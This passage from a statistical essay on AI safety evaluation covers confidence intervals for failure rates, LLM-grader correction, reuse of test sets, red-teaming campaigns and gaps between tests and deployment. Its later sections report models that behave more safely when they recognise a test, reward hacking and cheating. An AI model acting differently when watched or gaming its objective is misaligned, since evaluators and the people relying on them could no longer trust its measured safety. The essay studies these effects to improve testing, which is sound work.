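At λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and at λ = 0 it ignores the grader. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the λ that minimises the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also proved that, for pass/fail verdicts, no other method of this general kind improves on PPI++ with the best λ.

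Their variance formulas give the following normal half-widths for 1,000 graded responses, 200 human labels, a real failure rate of 2.5% and a sensitivity of 80%.

| Method | Specificity 99% | Specificity 97% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.5 points | 3.7 points |
| PPI | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |

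When failures are rare, even a grader with 97% specificity produces more false flags than correct ones. Ordinary PPI then gives a wider interval than the human labels alone.

Under McDiarmid's inequality, PPI has a half-width of 19.7 points, while the 200 human labels alone give 9.6. PPI's interval is wider because replacing one labelled response can change the difference between the human and grader labels from −1 to 1, which makes the constant 2/200. For PPI++ the constant is (1 + λ)/200, so the interval is narrowest at λ = 0, which means discarding the grader. As with paired comparisons of two models, the bound doesn't account for the covariance that produces the gain in precision.

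### When the corrections break down

The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable as J approaches zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for graders marking answers to biology questions. For one combination of grader and model, J was only 0.09, and its interval included zero. Dividing by 0.09 would multiply McDiarmid's half-width for 1,000 items by 11, to about 48 points. PPI++ works better with a poor grader because it can reduce λ.

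Problems also arise when the human-labelled responses differ from those in the test. Suppose a tester builds a labelled set in which half the responses are failures. If the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, its failure rate on that set is 9.5 points lower than the human one. PPI would add those 9.5 points to the grader's rate on the test and estimate a failure rate of 12.5% instead of 2.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 2.5%, because it needs only the sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

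But sensitivity can change from one model to another. Suppose a second model also has a flag rate of 3%, but its failures are subtler and the grader catches only 40% of them. Its real failure rate is 5.1%. A tester who reuses the grader's error rates on the first model would report 2.5% for both and conclude they are equally safe. Fiedler found a worse case among the biology questions, where reusing error rates gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate model. Comparing J between models can reveal the problem, but it requires human labels for each model.

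Using the same human labels to tune a grader and to correct it is another source of error. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated this with 10% of the data labelled, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. Tuning on one part of the labels and correcting with another, then swapping the parts, restored most of the coverage.

Rare failures are difficult for all these methods. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports severe undercoverage for a method of this kind on a rare-event dataset with few labels. Suppose the grader flags none of 1,000 responses, and neither the grader nor human reviewers find a failure in another 200. The labelled sample then has no failures, so it can't be used to estimate the grader's sensitivity. PPI estimates a failure rate of 0% with a zero-width interval, although the exact upper limit from the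 human labels is 1.5%.

The 1,000 passes become useful once the tester has separate evidence that the grader catches failures. If the grader caught 80 of 100 known failures, its sensitivity is at least 71%, and the upper limit for the model's failure rate is 0.5%. This limit assumes that the model's failures are no harder to catch than the known ones.

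## What if the items were selected, reused or adapted?

The bounds in the previous sections assume that evaluators draw items at random and that those items have not influenced the model. Evaluators often break one of these conditions. Some violations are harmless, but others make the interval's coverage unreliable.

### Drawing from a fixed item bank

Suppose a tester has a bank of 2,000 items, 60 of which the model would fail, and picks 1,000 at random without using any item twice. The draws are dependent. If the model fails the first item, it would fail only 59 of the remaining 1,999, so the chance that it fails the next one drops from 3% to 2.95%.

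This dependence makes the measured rate more stable, because a run of early failures leaves fewer failures to draw later. Hoeffding showed in 1963 that his bound still holds. The expected value of any continuous convex function of the total is no higher without replacement than with it. His proof uses the exponential function, which is convex, so the rest of the proof still applies and the half-width for 1,000 items is still 4.3 points.

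Serfling found a tighter bound in 1974. It replaces n in the exponent with n / (1 − (n − 1)/N), where N is the size of the bank, as Bardenet and Maillard explain in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2015). For a sample of 1,000 items, the half-width falls to 3.0 points if the bank holds 2,000 items and to 4.1 if it holds 10,000. Bardenet and Maillard improved the formula slightly for samples of more than half the bank, so that the half-width reaches zero when the tester uses every item.

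The exact method also has a version for this case, with the hypergeometric distribution in place of the binomial. For 30 failures in 1,000 items drawn from a bank of 2,000, it lowers the one-sided upper limit from 4.05% to about 3.7%.

These narrower intervals apply only to the model's failure rate on the bank itself, and they assume that each item has a fixed verdict. If the model's responses vary between runs, the measured failure rate is still random even when the tester runs the whole bank once, so the tester should use Hoeffding's original half-width.

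### Choosing the best of 50 checkpoints

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may release the one that fails least often on a test. That checkpoint's measured failure rate will, on average, be lower than its true rate. If 50 checkpoints all have a true rate of 3% and their failures are independent, the lowest of the 50 measured rates will be about 1.9% on average.

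If the developers fix all 50 checkpoints before testing, the union bound corrects for this, as it did for the worst of ten categories. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies it to competing models. With 1,000 items, the half-width rises from 4.3 points for one checkpoint to 6.2 for 50, and to only 9.4 for a million. The developers can test every checkpoint on the same items, because the union bound doesn't require the checkpoints' results to be independent.

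The correction can still change a decision. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, each checkpoint's exact upper limit can have only a 0.1% chance of error. If the best checkpoint has 30 failures, its limit rises from 4.05% to 5.1%, which is too high to support a claim that the model fails less than 5% of the time.

Alternatively, the developers could choose a checkpoint using 500 items and measure its failure rate on the other 500. The half-width is then 6.1 points, about the same as the union bound gives with all 1,000. They are more likely to pick a slightly worse checkpoint when choosing with half the items, but the final measurement needs no correction.

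### When earlier results shape the next checkpoint

Suppose the developers look at the 30 failures, train the model to refuse exactly those requests, and rerun the test. The new checkpoint passes all 1,000 items, so the exact upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. Its true failure rate is still close to 3%, because the training changed its behaviour on only those 30 requests.

The union bound over the tested checkpoints fails here because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires each checkpoint to stay the same whichever test set the tester draws. With a different test set, the developers would have trained a different checkpoint.

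Developers can overfit to a test even if they see only summary statistics. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could predict labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a predictor. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%. Hoeffding's half-width for 10,000 examples is 1.4 points, so the interval was far above the true accuracy of 50%.

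A union bound can still work if it covers every checkpoint the developers might have produced. Dwork and colleagues count these checkpoints based on how much the developers learn from each test. If the developers learn only whether each checkpoint met a target, two checkpoints could follow the first test, four could follow the second, and so on. Over 50 tests, there are about 2^50 possible checkpoints, and the half-width for 1,000 items is 13.8 points. If the target can be met in at most three of the 50 tests, there are only 251,175 possible checkpoints and the half-width is 9.0 points.

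### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, lets developers reuse a hidden test set, or holdout. It builds on the team's first study of the problem, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). For each new checkpoint, the algorithm compares the failure rate on the hidden set with the rate on a second set that the developers can use freely. If the rates differ by less than a threshold, the developers see only the rate on the second set. If they differ by more, the developers see the hidden set's rate with random noise added, which uses up one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm returns no more results. Noise in both the threshold and the reported hidden-set rates limits how much any single hidden item affects what the developers learn.

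Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the true rate until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as few of them draw on the budget. But the constants in the theorem are very large. For 50 questions, a budget of one and a distance of five percentage points, it requires about 5.1 million hidden items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these values for direct use. With much looser settings and 10,000 hidden items, Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting in their simulation.

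Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. It releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. If the margin is 10 points, a failure rate can improve only about ten times before it reaches zero, which limits how much the developers can learn. For a margin η and t tests, the probability that the displayed score misses the lowest true rate so far by more than ε + η is at most

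exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1).

With 1,000 items and 50 tests, the best margin is about 10 points and the total error allowance is about 32 points.

| Use of 1,000 items | 95% half-width | Rates covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One checkpoint, tested once | 4.3 points | That checkpoint |
| 500 for development, 500 kept for one final test | 6.1 points | The final checkpoint |
| 50 checkpoints fixed in advance | 6.2 points | All 50 |
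| 50 adaptive checkpoints, at most three "yes" answers | 9.0 points | All 50 |
| 50 adaptive checkpoints, any yes/no answers | 13.8 points | All 50 |
| 50 adaptive checkpoints, Ladder | 32 points | The lowest true rate so far |

The Ladder keeps displaying an earlier checkpoint's score even if a later one fails far more often, which is a drawback for safety testing. The developers would have to release the checkpoint that earned the score or test the later one separately. The Ladder's guarantee also weakens when several teams share one test set. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts.

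These are worst-case figures, and ordinary reuse may do much less damage. Blum and Hardt also analysed submissions to a real Kaggle competition, where the errors on the ordinary leaderboard were generally within the range expected from chance. But a developer can't tell from the reused test alone whether overfitting has occurred. Keeping 500 items for a single final test is simpler than either algorithm and gives a narrower guaranteed interval for the model the developer wants to release.

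### A red-teaming campaign is one trial

In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail. The search is often adaptive, with each probe depending on the responses to earlier ones. Kaur argues that the whole campaign is then the unit, so an expert who sends 100 such probes has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

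Suppose one operator runs a campaign of 1,000 probes and finds 30 failures. Replacing the operator could change every probe and every verdict, so McDiarmid's constant for the operator is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Estimating how often such campaigns succeed requires many campaigns. Twenty independent campaigns with no success give an exact upper limit of 13.9% on the success rate, and showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 campaigns with no success.

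A single campaign can give a narrow interval, but only for the average success probability of the probes it used. Each probe has some probability of success given everything that came before it, and its verdict is 0 or 1, so the martingale proof still works. With 95% confidence, the measured rate over 1,000 probes is within 4.3 percentage points of the average of those probabilities. This average describes the campaign rather than the model, because another operator would have chosen different probes with different probabilities.

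Kaur also shows that the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how well the procedure distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose the procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence, if an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. But if the procedure succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns in a row divide the odds by only 7.6. These success and failure rates are illustrations, not estimates for real procedures.

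To estimate the procedure's success rate against unsafe models, testers need a model known to have the dangerous capability. If nine of ten campaigns against it succeed, the one-sided exact lower limit for that success rate is 61%. If testers use 61% instead of 90%, a failed campaign divides the odds that a model is unsafe by only 2.3.

### When can attack success rates be compared?

Testers often compare models or attack methods by their attack success rates, which are failure rates measured under attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The true rates must be worth comparing, and each measured rate must be a valid estimate of its true rate. A confidence interval doesn't show whether either condition holds.

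They discuss a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The 31% came from a single response to each prompt, while the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses, so the two percentages estimate different quantities. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful response on each attempt has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts. With 100 prompts for each method, McDiarmid's half-width would be 13.6 points, so sampling error alone probably wouldn't explain the gap. Adding prompts would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't make the two rates comparable.

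Chouldechova and colleagues then collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. The success rate for a single response stayed at around 20% except under the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one success rose at much less random settings, because extra randomness gave a small chance of success to many prompts that had almost none before. Two settings could therefore differ greatly or hardly at all, depending on which score was used.

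The prompts must also represent the intended kind of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study used to test for violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly be allowed for two. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Comparisons between models also require the grader to make similar errors on each model's responses.

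### From test items to deployment

Even if a developer uses the test items only once, the test may reveal little about failures in deployment. As the example of a model that fails in only one language showed, a test result bounds the deployment failure rate only if an assumption links the distribution of test items, Q, to the distribution of deployment requests, P. In the extreme case that Kaur describes, the requests on which the model fails have almost no probability under Q and almost all the probability under P, so even a very long test may find no failures.

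Kaur compared the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from the dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 against the user queries. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with.

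Total variation distance is one way to relate the failure rates under P and Q. It is the largest difference, d, between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of requests. The requests on which the model fails form one such set, so the two failure rates differ by at most d. If responses are random, the same limit holds for the expected failure rates.

This limit is little use when failures are rare. In the running example, the exact upper limit is 4.05%, so claiming a deployment failure rate below 5% requires d to be less than 0.95 percentage points. After 520 items with no failures, claiming a failure rate below 1% requires d to be less than 0.43 points.

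Real distances are probably much larger. If a detector can tell test conversations from real ones, its accuracy puts a lower limit on d. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) tested 37 open models on this task, using 500 conversations. The best model had an AUROC, the probability of rating a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, of 0.714. Since d is at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)), this estimate implies a distance of at least 24 percentage points between the two kinds of conversation.

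Part of that distance may be harmless, because many of the models relied on the format of the prompts, and d includes formatting differences even if they don't affect failures. A tester could instead compute d over a short list of categories, such as languages, but would then have to assume that the model's failure rate within each category is the same in testing and deployment.

A limit on ratios works better for rare failures. If no kind of request is more than r times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment failure rate is at most r times the test rate. With r = 3, the upper limit of 0.57% after 520 clean items becomes 1.7%. This assumption is also hard to justify, because any kind of deployment request missing from the test makes r infinite.

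### Testing on real conversations

Developers with records of real use can avoid part of this problem by sampling from them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took random conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next response. They compared the resulting failure rates with those measured after release. Across 60 combinations of model and type of failure, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate.

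The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking, in which the model games its objective instead of doing the task. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the later rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The two rates differ by only 0.034 percentage points, so even a total variation distance that small would allow an error of this size. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, such as the tools available to the model. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

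The simulation outperformed OpenAI's usual tests most when failure rates had changed a lot. Those tests use real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times, and the usual tests did so seven times. Overall, however, the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the previous model.

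Selecting items on which an old model failed also biases comparisons with a new one. Suppose each model fails on 300 of 10,000 items, with 150 in common. If the tester keeps only the old model's 300 failures, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on half. The new model then appears to fail half as often, although both fail on 3% of the full set.

### Models that recognise a test

Even if test items have the same distribution as real requests, a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. The expected score is then the failure rate under test conditions, and adding items only makes the estimate of that rate more precise. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

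Several experiments suggest that models look safer when they are aware of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and had inflated safety scores. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

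Nayan and colleagues measured the effect of wording with 200 harmful prompts and 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original prompts, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Since both statements had similar effects, the experiment doesn't show that compliance fell because the models believed they were being tested. The models may have treated either statement as a warning.

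Tests can also overstate the failure rate. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. A tester therefore can't assume that a measured failure rate is a lower limit on the real one.

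Developers don't always report the size of the effect. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judge found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, the worst-case range is very wide. If awareness could have changed the verdict in 43% of 1,000 transcripts, 30 observed failures would be compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 0% to 46% in the same situations without awareness.

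A tester can estimate the effect of test recognition by running the same items with and without signs of a test, although the estimate covers only the signs the tester thought to change. If recognition changes the failure rate by at most b points, we can add b to the half-width, as we did for a range of graders. The line that peralice added to one prompt reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate by 27 points. If b is 27, the half-width is 31.3 points for 1,000 items and 27.4 points for 100,000.
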